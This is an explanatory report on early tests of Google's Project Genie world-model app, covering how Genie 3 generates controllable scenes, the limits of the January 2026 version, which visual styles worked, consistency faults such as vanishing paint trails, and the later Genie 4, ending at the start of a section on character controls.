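# Early hands-on tests of Google's Project Genie

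## What was Project Genie at launch, and who tested it?

Project Genie is an experimental web app from Google. A user describes a place and a character, or supplies a picture, and the app generates a moving scene that the user controls with the keyboard. Rivas, Breece and Chambers (2026), in *Project Genie*, announced its release on 29 January 2026 to adults in the United States who subscribed to Google AI Ultra, the company's most expensive AI plan. The app combined Genie 3, which generated the scene, with the image model Nano Banana Pro and Google's general-purpose model Gemini.

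Genie 3 was then about six months old. Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, had demonstrated Genie 1 in February 2024 and Genie 2 in December 2024 but released neither to the public, according to *World Model News* (2026), a post by Starling Lab, a Stanford and University of Southern California initiative on the integrity of digital records. Google DeepMind announced Genie 3 on 5 August 2025 and gave early access only to a small group of academics and creators (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, *Genie 3*, 2025). The January app was therefore most outsiders' first chance to try a Genie model.

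In The Verge's *Google’s AI helped me make bad Nintendo knockoffs*, Diego Rivas, a product manager at Google DeepMind, told the reporter Jay Peters that the company wanted to learn about uses for the app that it had not thought of. It already had film-making and interactive teaching material in mind. Shlomi Fruchter, a research director at Google DeepMind, told Peters that Google did not yet expect people to use the app every day. Google did not present the app as finished or as mainly for games, but most of the people who wrote about it judged it as a game.

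### World models and game engines

Genie 3 is a world model, an AI system that predicts how an environment will change, including in response to a user's actions. In Google's *Ask a Techspert*, Fruchter, who leads the Genie work with the research scientist Jack Parker-Holder, compares world models to language models. A language model acquires a representation of language by learning to predict the next word, and a world model acquires a representation of the world by learning to predict what happens next, given a sequence of actions. Parker-Holder credits a 2018 paper by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber with popularising the term among developers. A world model could in principle predict touch or smell, but Genie 3 predicts only what a camera would see.

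A conventional video game, by contrast, runs on a game engine, which is software that produces the game from stored geometry, rules and code. A wall is stored as a set of coordinates in the computer's memory. When the player turns the camera, the engine calculates where those coordinates fall on the screen and draws the wall there. A rule in the code stops the player from walking through it. If the player leaves the room and returns, the wall is the same because its coordinates have not changed.

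Genie 3 has no wall in that sense. Fruchter says that the model simulates everything from end to end "with no game engine running in the background". The technology site TechSpot describes the output of world models as video that appears interactive because it changes with the user's commands, with no continuous 3D geometry beneath it. The method is autoregressive generation: the model produces each new frame of video from the frames it has already produced and the user's latest input. One can write the task as a probability:

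P(next frame | frames so far, inputs so far, description of the world)

The bar means "given". The model produces a frame that is likely under this distribution, adds it to the list of frames, takes in the next key press and repeats the calculation. At 24 frames a second, it has about 42 milliseconds for each round, and a one-minute session has 1,440 frames. Parker-Holder and Fruchter point out that the history the model must take into account keeps growing.

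Fruchter's example is a ball lying on the floor. In a game engine, the ball rolls away when the player bumps into it because a programmer has given it a shape and a mass, and the physics code calculates its path. In Genie 3, the ball rolls because the model predicts that frames of somebody walking into a ball will be followed by frames of the ball rolling. Nobody has to program the ball, which is why a sentence of text is enough to make a new world. But nothing outside the prediction guarantees that the ball will roll, or that it will still be there a moment later.

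Starling Lab's test shows the same process from the user's side. The tester gave the app Dorothea Lange's photograph of migrant workers in the 1930s Dust Bowl, then turned the viewpoint to face the other way. The photograph doesn't show what was behind Lange's camera, so Genie 3 generated a dusty landscape in keeping with the period. It generates only the parts of a world that the user visits or looks at. Starling Lab contrasts this with Gaussian splatting, which reconstructs a real place in three dimensions from dozens or hundreds of photographs or video frames.

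Consistency means that things in a generated world stay as they were when the user moves on, looks away or comes back. A game engine provides this almost automatically, but a world model has to achieve it. Parker-Holder and Fruchter call autoregressive generation a harder technical problem than generating an entire video, since inaccuracies tend to accumulate. Video generators such as OpenAI's Sora and Google's Veo make clips that viewers watch but don't control. Genie 3 has to respond to key presses it can't predict, and any error in one frame becomes part of the input for the next. Google nonetheless described Genie 3's worlds as largely consistent for several minutes, with a visual memory of up to about one minute.

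### A session from prompt to download

Subscribers started a session by signing in to the Google Labs website with a personal Google account. Google's help page, *Get started with Project Genie*, lists the steps. Its October 2026 version includes a feature that Google added in May, but the steps otherwise match the January accounts. At busy times users had to queue, and when their turn came they had 30 seconds to create a world. Worlds did not use the credits that subscribers spend on some other Google AI tools.

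The user then filled in two text boxes, one for the environment and one for the character, according to Road to VR's *Google’s Project Genie Makes Real-time Explorable Virtual Worlds*. The environment might be an underwater scene with plenty of coral. The character description could cover whether the figure moved on foot, on wheels or through the air, and how it affected its surroundings. Google's *Create new worlds in Project Genie with these 4 tips*, from March 2026, recommended short declarative statements. It also told people who uploaded an image to choose one with the character in the centre and enough background to define the place. Those who did not want to write could open a ready-made world from a gallery, rework somebody else's prompts, or let the app choose at random.

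Nano Banana Pro first drew a still preview image, which Google calls a world sketch, and Genie 3 then generated the world from it. Before that happened, the user could accept the sketch or change it through a third text box, for example by asking for a bigger sword or autumn leaves on the trees. The user had most control over appearance at this stage, because no such box was available once the scene was moving. The user also chose between a first-person view (through the character's eyes) and a third-person view (from outside, with the character visible).

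Clicking "Next" sent the sketch to Genie 3, and after a few moments the scene began to move. Automatic content filters could refuse a prompt, a preview image or a world, and a later filter could block something an earlier one had allowed. Peters once received a complete world sketch, but the app then refused to let him enter the world.

Once inside, the user had 60 seconds, and a progress bar at the top of the screen showed the time remaining. As in many computer games, the W, A, S and D keys moved the character, the space bar made it jump or rise, and the arrow keys turned the camera. Google's servers streamed the picture to the browser, so the app could have input lag, a delay between pressing a key and seeing its effect. Google listed slow controls among the known faults from the first day.

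When the minute ended, the user could download a video of the session, start again with the same prompts, or make something new. Only the video could be kept. In a February column for The Verge's weekly newsletter, The Stepback, titled *AI can't make good video game worlds yet*, Peters noted that users could not take what they had generated into a conventional game engine. This was because there was no stored geometry to export. According to Google's help page, "revisiting" a world means generating it again from the same prompts, and the result can differ, so Starling Lab's statement that users could re-enter a world after the minute was up is only loosely true. A tester therefore could not reliably check a fault by returning to the same spot in the same world.

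### The limits of the January version

The video had no sound. By Peters's account, it had a resolution of about 720p and ran at about 24 frames a second, the same figures Google had given for Genie 3 in August 2025. By March 2026, Google DeepMind's *Create your own worlds*, the Genie 3 product page, gave a range of 20 to 24 frames a second.

The app offered less than the model behind it in two respects. Parker-Holder and Fruchter had described Genie 3 as capable of a few minutes of continuous interaction, but Project Genie limited it to 60 seconds. They had also demonstrated "promptable world events", typed instructions that change a world while the user is in it, for example by changing the weather or adding a character. Rivas and colleagues stated at launch that the prototype did not yet include these. Testers in January could write whatever they liked before a session, but during it they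 could only move, jump and look around.

Google warned in the same launch post that worlds might not look true to life, might depart from the prompt or from real-world physics, and might contain characters that were hard to control. Testers later reported several of these faults, and their tests give some idea of how often users ran into them and how much they mattered.

Only Ultra subscribers who were at least 18 and in the United States could make worlds, and Google excluded the business version of the plan. People without the plan could only look at worlds in the gallery. The plan's full price was $249.99 a month, though Creative Bloq's *Can Google's Project Genie really 'make Mario and Zelda games'* gives a rate of $124.99 a month for people who signed up for three months, or about $375 in all. These limits probably help explain why so few of the many articles published in Project Genie's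 first week describe a session by their own author.

### The testers and the second-hand reports

The table lists the early accounts from people who used the app, ordered by how much detail each gives about the test conditions.

| Who | When | Access | What they tried |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jay Peters, The Verge | Published 29 January 2026 | From Google, in the days before launch | Two worlds made by Google, a rolling ball and a racetrack; imitations of *Super Mario 64*, *Metroid Prime* and *The Legend of Zelda: Breath of the Wild*; a *Kingdom Hearts* world, which the app blocked |
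| Starling Lab | Published 2 February 2026 | After launch, apparently through a subscription | One scene, from a 1930s photograph by Dorothea Lange |
| Users of X, in posts that Creative Bloq collected | Posted 29 to 31 January 2026 | Mostly unstated | Worlds in the style of *Grand Theft Auto* and *Harry Potter*, among others |

Rebecca Bellan of TechCrunch also tried the January version.

Peters's article is the fullest of these. He tried both worlds that Google had prepared and worlds of his own, reported failures as well as successes, and asked the people responsible about them. Google gave him access, and the games site Kotaku also reported that he had it before the official release. Early access may have made his results better or worse. According to Google's help page, stream quality can fall when the servers are busy, and they had few users before launch. But the app was still changing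 while he tested it, and it stopped producing worlds based on *Super Mario 64* shortly before he published. Peters also conceded that he was probably not using the app as Google intended. His February column relies on the same kind of testing by the same person, so it is not a second, independent trial.

Starling Lab's post is useful because its author wanted something different from the app. The lab works on ways to establish whether digital material is authentic, and it wanted to know whether a casual viewer could mistake a generated place for a real one. The lack of goals or scores doesn't matter for that question. However, the post describes only one scene, generated from one photograph, and its author is unnamed.

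Users' clips need to be treated with more care, because they show little more than that the app could produce a certain kind of picture. People tend to post their most striking results, often without the prompt, and viewers can't tell how many attempts came before. Recordings also don't reveal input lag, because they show when the character moved but not when the user pressed the key. One user whose post Creative Bloq reproduced had asked for a game better than the then-unreleased *Grand Theft Auto VI* and declared the result the future of gaming. Creative Bloq's writer, judging only from the clips, saw an environment with little to do except look around.

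Some articles read like tests but are not. Harper's *Google DeepMind Launches Project Genie For AI-Generated Worlds, Try It Here*, written for the hardware site HotHardware, is best read as informed commentary on other people's footage. Harper praises the app's "convincing sense of space and consequence" and gives the example of Link, the hero of the *Zelda* games, opening his paraglider automatically when he jumps off a cliff. But Harper describes no session of his own, and the example matches the *Breath of the Wild* world that Peters had made and filmed, in which the paraglider took Peters by surprise. Harper adds that in the original game the player has to press a button to open the glider. He also credits Genie with letting people alter worlds through further prompts "rather than just exploring them". In January, people could do this to the sketch beforehand and in remixes afterwards,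 but not while a world was running.

Kotaku's article is openly a report on Peters's clips. Road to VR describes the interface in detail but doesn't recount a session, and its writer's opinions are about what such a system might one day do in a headset. Articles like these are good evidence of prices, menus and the public reaction, but weak evidence of how well the worlds worked. The number of articles is also misleading, because many of them repeat the same few *Mario* and *Zelda* clips.

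### From Genie 3 to Genie 4

The version these people used is no longer available. On 19 May 2026 Google let users start a world at a real place in the United States (Rivas, Herbert and Segaran, 2026, *Simulate real-world places with Project Genie and Street View*). Genie 3 started from Street View photographs and generated what followed, in a style such as an undersea world or black-and-white film if the user wished. The same update began extending access to adults worldwide on the $200-a-month Ultra plan. In October the help page still listed sessions as 60 seconds long. On 27 October Google announced Genie 4, which generates sound as well as pictures, as a research preview for trusted testers (ケータイ Watch, 2026, *グーグル、リアルタイムで世界を生成・操作できるAIモデル「Genie 4」発表*). On 18 November Google opened it to eligible Ultra subscribers in Project Genie (Rivas and Kumar, 2026, *Genie 4 is now available*). Users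 could now change a world by typing during the session, and the sound ranged from background noise to characters' dialogue (Google's announcement, quoted in らぼまる, 2026, *Genie 4、Google AI Ultra対象ユーザーに提供開始*). Subscribers to the cheaper AI Pro plan could join a waiting list. Genie 3 stayed in the app and was also updated. *Google opens Project Genie with Genie 4 for AI Ultra users* (AlternativeTo, 2026) lists three-minute sessions and real-time events among its additions, so even users who choose the older model today get longer sessions and more control than Peters had in January.

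## Which kinds of worlds came out well, and which badly?

The January version did best with worlds in an artistic style, according to Rebecca Bellan's *I built marshmallow castles in Google's new AI world generator* (TechCrunch, 29 January 2026). She got good results when she asked for styles such as claymation (animation with clay models), watercolour, anime or classic cartoon. Prompts for photorealistic or cinematic worlds often produced something that looked like a video game.

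For the castle in her title, which stood in the clouds, Bellan asked for marshmallow walls, a river of chocolate sauce, candy trees and a claymation look, and the result charmed her. This was a forgiving test, because nobody has seen a marshmallow castle and so nobody can say that a turret is in the wrong place or that the light on the walls is wrong. A photorealistic street is harder, because viewers know how brick, skin and walking people look and notice small errors. Her contrast between the two kinds of world therefore partly reflects how strictly people judge each. She also reports a tendency without giving a count, so subscribers can't tell from her article how often photorealistic prompts would disappoint.

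Bellan's finding fits poorly with Google's description of the model. Google DeepMind says Genie 3 generates "photorealistic environments" from simple text descriptions, and some of the press repeated the word. Thurrott's *Google’s Project Genie Can Generate Photorealistic Worlds You Can Explore* uses it in the headline, although the article adds that Genie 3 can't always recreate real locations in detail or produce readable text. Bellan's article also names the styles in which the problem appeared, while Google's launch post gives only a general warning.

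### Worlds that began as photographs

Somebody who uploads a photograph may want the generated world to match it, or may only want a world that looks plausible. A photograph shows its subject from one position, so a model can match only what is visible in it and can at best make the rest plausible.

Bellan gave the app a photograph of her office and asked for a world that matched it exactly. The app produced similar furniture in a different layout, even though the photograph showed where the furniture stood. A stranger to the office would have had no reason to think that anything had moved, but the room was still not fully plausible, because Bellan found it sterile and digital in appearance.

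Nano Banana Pro might have moved the furniture when it drew the world sketch, or Genie 3 might have moved it when it turned the sketch into a moving scene. The difference matters because a user can see and correct a bad sketch but could not, in January, correct a running world. In October 2026, Google still listed "World does not look like input image" among the app's known issues. It offered no remedy and explained only that Genie 3 is an early research model.

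She had more luck with a photograph of a stuffed toy on a desk. The toy became the character and moved about the desk, and some of the objects reacted as it went past. This was hardly a test of fidelity, because the photograph supplied the toy's appearance and surroundings, and a stuffed toy has no real way of walking that the model could get wrong. The test shows that Genie 3 could pick out a likely character in an ordinary snapshot, give it believable movement, and treat at least part of the background as objects rather than a backdrop. A toy on a desk is closer to a cartoon than an office is, so the result fits Bellan's general pattern even though it began with a real photograph.

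Starling Lab's test with a Dorothea Lange photograph is the hardest to fit into that pattern. Genie 3 invented everything outside the frame, yet the tester found the scene realistic enough to be "uncomfortable". For about the first 30 seconds, the lighting was consistent, the buildings were plausible and the details suited the 1930s, but then the picture deteriorated. Starling Lab concluded that a casual viewer could easily have mistaken the place for a real one.

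That conclusion is the tester's estimate, since the post describes no experiment with viewers. Starling Lab also works on labels for synthetic media, so it has a professional interest in how deceptive such scenes are. But its judgement is compatible with Bellan's, because she compared a generated office with a room she knew well, while hardly anybody alive knows what stood behind Lange's camera. A dusty field also constrains a model less than a furnished room does. The Lange test therefore shows that the generated scene was highly plausible, but nobody could check its fidelity.

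Starling Lab compared Genie 3 with SHARP, an Apple model that also turns a single photograph into a three-dimensional scene. SHARP only adds depth to what the photograph shows, so the illusion breaks when a user steps well outside the original view. Genie 3 also generates scenery beyond the photograph's edges. The tester found no seam between Lange's part of the scene and the model's, and could tell them apart only from prior knowledge of the photograph.

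The missing seam is a success in a game but a serious fault in a historical archive, because somebody could record a walk through the scene and pass it off as footage of a real place. Starling Lab found no label in the picture and no C2PA manifest, which is a record of a file's origin attached to the file. According to Gangwar (2026), in *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move*, everything the newer Genie 4 generates carries SynthID, Google's invisible watermark for AI-generated content. The watermark can identify a clip as AI-generated, but it doesn't show which parts of the scene Lange photographed.

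In May 2026, Google added a Street View option that gave Genie 3 better source material than a single snapshot of an office, at least for places Google's cars had photographed. The underlying difficulty remained, because Genie 3 still generated what came after the starting view.

### Mistakes in the sketch

Some errors came from Nano Banana Pro, in the world sketch it made before Genie 3 ran. Bellan found that changes to the sketch did not always work as intended, and that a request for green hair could produce purple hair. This was one of the less disruptive errors, because the user could see the wrong colour and ask again before starting the 60-second session.

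Chandler Kilpatrick had a better experience with the same feature. In Learn Prompting's *Google Just Unveiled AI-Generated Worlds* (30 January 2026), he describes making a world in which the user flies around Chicago. He changed the weather several times at the sketch stage and settled on a blizzard. Covering a whole city in snow may be easier for an image model than recolouring one feature of one figure, but two anecdotes are not enough to establish that.

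Kilpatrick doesn't say how closely his Chicago resembled the real one, and the blizzard would have hidden much of the city. He warns that worlds "aren't always 'realistic'", that physics can behave strangely and that characters may pass through objects. Many of his warnings match the limitations in Google's launch post, so they are only weak independent support for Bellan's finding.

The real-time editing that Rivas and Kumar announced for Genie 4 gives a user who ends up with purple hair by mistake another chance to correct it after the sketch stage. This helps users fix mistakes, but it doesn't show that the app makes fewer of them.

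### What other users made

The ship in New Amsterdam, the Dutch settlement that became New York, is one of the better-documented user worlds because its maker, @levelsio, explained how he produced it. The robotics news site Rocking Robots reproduces his X post of 30 January 2026. He made the opening picture with Nano Banana Pro through Photo AI, an image-generation service. He was outside the United States and could not use Project Genie, so another user, @minchoi, ran the picture through it. @levelsio called the result a simulator and wrote that Genie 3 let people control the ship.

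His account shows that a user could decide much of a world's appearance in advance. The ship, the harbour and the style were all in a still picture that one person had made with an image model, and Genie 3 continued from there. The post is limited evidence about the ship's controls, because the person who praised them had not steered it.

An early tester, msabalau, described several more worlds in a Hacker News thread from about the same date. One was a walk on the Moon, with a NASA photograph as part of the prompt. Another put the user in Sherlock Holmes's rooms at 221B Baker Street, with Holmes and Watson present. A third was a night market in Taipei, which the user explored as a giant cup of bubble tea. The tester said the stalls differed from one another and sold different foods.

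The stalls are a good example of what the model did well. A short description of a night market doesn't specify the goods on every stall, and a weaker system might have repeated one stall down the whole street, but Genie 3 filled the gaps with suitable variety. Again, this shows only that the street was plausible. Nothing in the description suggests that it matched any particular market in Taipei, and viewers wouldn't expect realism from a scene with a walking cup of tea.

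Other users tried stranger combinations. A world-model developer with the username ollin collected some of them in the same thread, including an otter airline pilot with a duck on its head, walking through an airport inspired by the painter Mark Rothko. The list also had ordinary subjects, such as walks through various cities and a Dunkin' Donuts. TechSpot reproduced posts about a discarded cigarette packet in a station, a bear running through an earthquake in Japan, and "Main Street USA". The last came from a text prompt, and the admiring user who posted it called it a video game.

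Users chose which of these clips to publish, and one post in TechSpot's article advertised "15 insane examples". An otter with a duck on its head is more fun to share than a realistic car park, so whimsical clips would probably dominate even if both kinds of world succeeded equally often. Their popularity therefore can't confirm what Bellan found. The clips do show that the app could sometimes produce attractive worlds of many kinds, including some with realistic subjects.

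New Atlas' *Google AI lets you explore any virtual world you can dream up* adds no test worlds of its own because its writer, who was in India, had not been able to try the app. The article's most detailed example, a blue ball that paints the white grass it rolls over, comes from Google's promotional video. The article also describes a session in which the YouTuber Bilawal Sidhu tried live examples with Parker-Holder and Rivas and ran into occasional bugs. The writer most wanted to try prompts based on real places, which Bellan had found the app handled worst.

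### Google's prompting advice

Google's help page includes two tips for when users can't control their character. Google recommends making the character prominent and placing it near the centre of an uploaded photograph. It also suggests trying a more game-like version if a "real world scenario" causes trouble. Google doesn't claim that either tip improves the picture.

Even so, the second tip supports part of what Bellan reported, because it implies that realistic scenes gave more trouble than game-like ones, at least with controls. It also presents a difficulty for anyone who wants realism, since the suggested fix for an unresponsive character is to give some of it up. The stuffed toy came close to satisfying both tips because it was an obvious character in a toy-like scene.

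The advice that Google published on 3 March 2026 was more optimistic. Google told users that a world could be photorealistic or look like a cartoon or video game, and did not suggest that any of these styles was riskier than the others. It recommended describing the place in detail, such as whether a forest was lush or wintry or a city was busy or empty. It also suggested adding sensory details to set the mood and using Gemini to help rewrite prompts. Such details may help the app produce the right kind of forest, but they would not have helped Bellan with her office, because the photograph already contained the details and the app rearranged them.

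Google Labs' *Interactive worlds. Generated in real-time*, the app's introductory page, gives complete sample prompts, including one for a photorealistic alpine meadow with a log cabin, a split-rail fence and three snowy peaks. The character is a shiba inu dog, "centered in the frame, angled like a 3rd person video game". Because Google's prompt specifies a game's camera angle, a subscriber who copied it should not have been surprised if the realistic meadow still looked like a game.

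Another sample prompt runs to 13 sentences. It describes a cardboard box with two short legs walking across a workbench, and it specifies the grain of the wood, the shadow under the box and a stop-motion style of movement. It also specifies that the box should press into the surface without sliding. Its statements are mostly direct, as the March advice recommends, but the prompt is far longer than that article's example. Google evidently thought it worth spelling out physical behaviour that a game engine would handle through its rules.

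The ready-made worlds on the same page tend to be playful. They include a clay landscape, a felt racetrack for a snail, and a living room that the user crosses as a cat on a robot vacuum cleaner. Others are natural scenes, including a rainforest and a wetland at night. Only one of the 16 worlds is described as based on a photograph, an old landscape picture that lets the user explore Yosemite from a different viewpoint. As with the Lange test, few visitors could compare the result with what the original photographer saw.

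### Possible reasons for the video-game look

These tests don't show why photorealistic prompts drifted towards the look of a game. Harper guesses that Google trained the model on many existing game worlds. If he is right, much of its training footage of a camera following a controllable character would have come from games, and the model might reproduce their look along with their movement. The quality of the worlds alone can't confirm this explanation.

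On Hacker News, the developer ollin listed "gradual loss of detail and drift towards videogamey behavior" among the limitations already seen in Genie 3 and still present in the app. He was describing a change during a session, whereas Bellan was describing the general appearance of her worlds, but the two could be connected. Losing detail would make a photograph look artificial because it depends on fine texture, while a smooth clay wall has less detail to lose. Starling Lab's scene, which was convincing at first and then softened, is consistent with this explanation. But it is only one scene, and gradual loss of detail doesn't explain why an office might look wrong from the start.

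The camera view may also have made some worlds look like games. Third-person views with a figure in the centre are familiar from games, and Google encouraged them in its advice. A tester could check this by running the same photograph in first person and third person and noting when, if ever, each version began to look like a game.

Google has since promoted Genie 4 partly on its realism. The model builds on Gemini Omni, Google's video-generating model, and Gangwar reports Google's claim that this anchors its worlds in real-world appearance and behaviour. Google also says that people in these worlds move naturally and respond to their surroundings. These claims address the weakness that Bellan found in January, but they are Google's description of its own model. A fairer comparison would be to give Genie 4 the same office photograph and check where it places the furniture.

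## Did the worlds stay the same from moment to moment?

The worlds mostly stayed the same, but the exceptions were easy to notice. In January 2026, Jay Peters of The Verge saw paint disappear and part of a road turn into grass, and stopped trusting the worlds to stay consistent. Bellan looked for such faults and described only one.

### Missing paint, lost road and a second Link

In Google's "Rollerball" world, the user rolls a blue ball around a snowy landscape and the ball leaves a trail of paint, so the ground should show everywhere it has been. Within the 60 seconds, Peters noticed that a streak was sometimes missing from ground he had already rolled over, and that the ball occasionally stopped laying paint, apparently at random.

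The two faults look alike on screen but have different causes. A streak goes missing when the model fails to reproduce something that happened earlier. The ball paints only as long as the model predicts that it will, so it stops painting if the model fails to continue a pattern that was visible in the most recent frames.

Google seems to have intended this world as a test of the model's memory. Google Labs describes a gallery world with a blue orb and a trail of paint, evidently the same one, as "testing Genie's memory of your actions". It also invites users to test the model's memory with their footprints in the snow in another gallery world, a narrow path up a mountain. Because Peters saw the fault in a world that Google had designed, a badly written prompt of his own can't explain it. He suspected his office Wi-Fi of adding to the input lag, but although a weak connection can delay or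 blur a picture, it is unlikely to replace a streak of paint with clean snow.

In the second Google world, "Backyard Racetrack", part of the track turned into grass near the end of the session. Peters doesn't say whether he was looking at that stretch when it changed or had come back to it. The second case is harder for the model, because it has to recover the road from older frames rather than the ones immediately before. The timing fits Google's statement that inaccuracies accumulate, but a single patch of grass is weak evidence of a trend.

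The third fault appeared in Peters's imitation of *Breath of the Wild*, where a second Link was briefly visible. Peters mentions it only in passing and doesn't say when it happened or how long it lasted. A third-person view normally keeps the hero on screen, so the model didn't need a long memory to show only one Link. An error in one frame can carry over into the next, but in this case the second Link disappeared.

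A user's clip seems to show something similar happening to the landscape. GAMINGbible's *Someone Just 'Created' an AI Pokémon Game, Thanks I Hate It*, published on 2 February 2026, describes a Pokémon-like world in which parts of the terrain disappeared and reappeared. The writer thought the AI was trying to remember what to load from the original image. Genie 3 had no stored scenery to load, unlike conventional games, where scenery sometimes appears late because the console has not finished loading it. The writer was openly hostile to AI-made games and does not mention whether the terrain came back in the same form. If it did, the earlier frames still held the information needed and the model had temporarily failed to use it. The writer also said the clip ran at 10 frames a second, well below the app's usual rate, which suggests that something else was wrong with the session or the recording.

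### Places that stayed the same

Bellan tested this more deliberately. Google's researchers had said that Genie 3 could remember what it had generated, so she went back to parts of her worlds that she had already seen. They were mostly unchanged. Her one counterexample was in a world where a cat explored a desk. Once, when she turned back to the right side of the desk, a second mug had appeared.

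She does not report how many places she revisited or how long she stayed away from each. Still, her test is the most direct evidence on this question from January, because she deliberately compared the same view before and after. She was looking for errors and usually found none, which also counts in the model's favour.

Starling Lab's Dust Bowl scene gradually lost detail, unlike Peters's road, which changed into something else. The scene's textures and shapes softened after about 30 seconds, but nothing in the account suggests that a building vanished or moved.

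Harper found Genie 3's sense of space much more convincing than that of AI-generated *Doom* and *Minecraft* clones, which he thought kept almost no track of their surroundings. He probably relied on other people's footage of Project Genie, but accounts of the older systems support his low opinion of them. One of those systems was Oasis, a *Minecraft* imitation from Decart and Etched that generated each frame from the one before. The software developer Simon Willison noted that whenever a player looked straight up at the sky or down at the ground, the model lost the existing scene and generated a new world (Willison (2024), in *Genie 2*).

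One extra mug on a desk is a small mistake compared with those of Google's earlier models. GameNGen, which imitated *Doom*, lost track of unseen enemies and the player's ammunition within a few seconds, according to *Genie 3: Google's "world model" builds interactive environments*, from the German technology site heise. Genie 2 did better, but its memory lasted only about 10 seconds in most simulations, according to Ars Technica's *DeepMind reveals Genie 3 “world model” that creates real-time interactive simulations* (2025).

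### How a model remembers without a map

A game engine would store the paint in "Rollerball" just as it stores a wall. It also stores facts the player can't see. *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026) gives the example of a locked door, which the engine records as locked until something changes it.

Genie 3 has no such record. When the user turns back towards an old paint trail, the model has to predict that view again from the frames and key presses so far. In effect, it must find the earlier frames that showed the same place and draw the paint as it would look from the new position.

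Parker-Holder and Fruchter call this consistency an "emergent capability", meaning that it arose from training, whereas a method such as Gaussian splatting gets its consistency from an explicit three-dimensional representation. Genie 3 may still have learned something that works like a rough map of space, as neural networks sometimes may. Popular AI makes the same point about Genie 4, whose internal workings Google has not described in enough detail for outsiders to tell. But the January app had no list of objects and positions to check a new frame against.

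Paint trails are especially hard for the model to reproduce. If it doesn't use the earlier frames of a desk, it can still generate one with a lamp and some papers, which may be close enough that the user doesn't notice the difference. But a paint trail's shape depends entirely on where the user rolled the ball. If the model doesn't use the right earlier frames, the most likely image of a snowy field is clean snow.

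One mistake can also make the next more likely. Suppose the user lays a trail of paint on the snow at second 10, and Genie 3 wrongly draws clean snow when the user passes the same spot at second 30. When the user returns at second 45, the history contains some frames with paint and some more recent frames without it, so Genie 3 has to predict from conflicting evidence.

### The frame arithmetic and Google's claim

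At 24 frames a second, a trail laid at second 10 belongs to frame 240 of the session's 1,440, and a user who comes back at second 45 is at frame 1,080. The distance between them is:

(45 − 10) × 24 = 840 frames

At 20 frames a second, the lower end of the range that Google later gave, the same 35 seconds would be 700 frames.

In August 2025, Parker-Holder and Fruchter wrote that Genie 3's environments stayed "largely consistent" for several minutes and that the model's visual memory reached "as far back as one minute ago". The January sessions lasted 60 seconds, so Peters's missing paint, his lost road and Bellan's second mug were all failures within the period that Google said the model could remember.

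Whether they contradict Google depends on how one reads the sentence. "As far back as" gives the longest time the model can remember something, so it may forget other things sooner, and "largely consistent" allows for exceptions. Google supported the claim with three frames from a generated Greek temple, at 0, 20 and 40 seconds, in which the trees beside the building stayed the same although they had gone in and out of view. That interval is longer than the 35 seconds in the example, but Google chose the clip, and the user had not altered the trees.

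The Genie 3 product page went further, describing the memory in March 2026 as "recalling changes from specific interactions for up to a minute" (Google DeepMind). A streak of paint left by the user's ball is such a change. The Verge's August 2025 report on Genie 3 also gave paint on a wall as an example of something that should still be there when the user turned back.

Google also states on the product page, without qualification, that the model recalls details it has shown before and that environments can "handle sustained interaction without degrading". Peters's results contradict the first claim if it means that recall always works. Starling Lab saw textures soften, which contradicts the second. Google also acknowledges on the app's help page that the picture sometimes gets darker over time.

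Nobody using the January app could see what happened beyond the one-minute memory, because sessions also ended after a minute. Shlomi Fruchter told Bellan that Google limited sessions because each one needed its own chip, so shorter sessions let it serve more people. He also thought longer sessions would add little to the testing, since the worlds were still limited in how much they could respond to the user.

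The three-minute sessions that AlternativeTo listed in November 2026 remove this restriction for Genie 3. They contain 4,320 frames at the same rate, and a trail from second 10 could be almost three minutes old by the end. A world can stay consistent for longer than the model's memory if the user keeps returning to the same places, because each visit puts the place back into the recent frames. But the model can also introduce an error on any visit, and may then repeat it.

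### Why Peters and Bellan came away with different impressions

Part of the difference was luck. The Road to VR article describes the worlds as probabilistic, meaning objects can behave slightly differently each time. A fault that spoiled one person's session might not occur in another's with the same prompt.

Suppose two testers each ran five independent sessions, and each session had a one-in-three chance of containing an obvious consistency fault. Each tester would then have a 21% chance of seeing faults in three or more sessions and a 46% chance of seeing them in no more than one. One tester could easily have called the worlds unreliable and the other called them mostly stable, even though the model was equally good for both. The one-in-three rate is invented, and neither journalist reported a total number of sessions. Peters describes five worlds that ran and mentions consistency faults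 in three of them, but he may have made others that he left out.

They also looked at different things. Peters could hardly have missed even a short gap in a paint trail on white ground or a road through grass, because these are high-contrast features that the user follows closely. Bellan may have missed small changes on a cluttered desk, such as a moved pencil.

Bellan and Peters were also answering somewhat different questions. Bellan wanted to know whether a place would be the same when she came back to it, and she could fairly report that it usually was. Peters wanted to know whether he could depend on the world while playing in it. One failure can be enough to show that he couldn't, because a player who has seen the road disappear once knows it might happen again. His distrust and her "for the most part" could both accurately describe a model that was right most of the time.

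Popular AI suggested a better test for Genie 4 on 30 October 2026, and it would have worked equally well in January. The tester puts an object behind a wall, moves away, comes back, and checks whether the same object is in the same place. Repeating this many times and counting every failure, including those from unimpressive runs, would separate luck from performance. Varying the time away, for example 5, 20 and 50 seconds, would also show whether Genie 3's memory faded steadily over the minute or failed at random. The January accounts don't show which happened, because the testers did not publish the times.

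### Drift in Genie 4

*Genie 4* (Hadsell, Rivas and Qi, 2026) describes the new model as steered with the help of Gemini models. According to Popular AI, Gemini 3.8 Flash monitors the frames as they arrive, plans the steps of an event and checks whether each step has happened. Nobody has described this kind of supervision for the January app, although checking that an event happened differs from checking that a mug is still where it was.

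Viewers soon reported familiar faults in Google's demonstration videos. Popular AI collected three from Hacker News: a second castle that appeared during a dragon flight, a castle tower that changed from square to round within about 11 seconds, and a motorcyclist who started without a helmet and later had one. Google's prompt for the motorcycle scene says the driver wears no helmet, so if the viewers are right, the model departed from the prompt as well as from its earlier frames. These are casual observations of edited footage, but anyone can check them against the videos.

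Google DeepMind's product page, *Genie 4*, lists keeping environments coherent first among the model's limitations. It warns that visual details and "object permanence" (whether things still exist when out of view) can drift over time. Google expects the drift to become more noticeable as a simulation runs longer, when the user moves around the scene, and after several complex edits by prompt. Such edits did not arise in January. The page also says Genie 4 supports around a minute of continuous interaction, compared with the few minutes Google claimed for Genie 3, and notes that Google shortened the sequences in its demonstrations.

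## How well could testers control their characters?

Both journalists who tested the January 2026 version at length struggled to steer their characters. Jay Peters wrote in The Verge that input lag would have made his worlds "basically unplayable" even if there had been something to do in them. Bellan liked the app much more but found navigation the most frustrating part.

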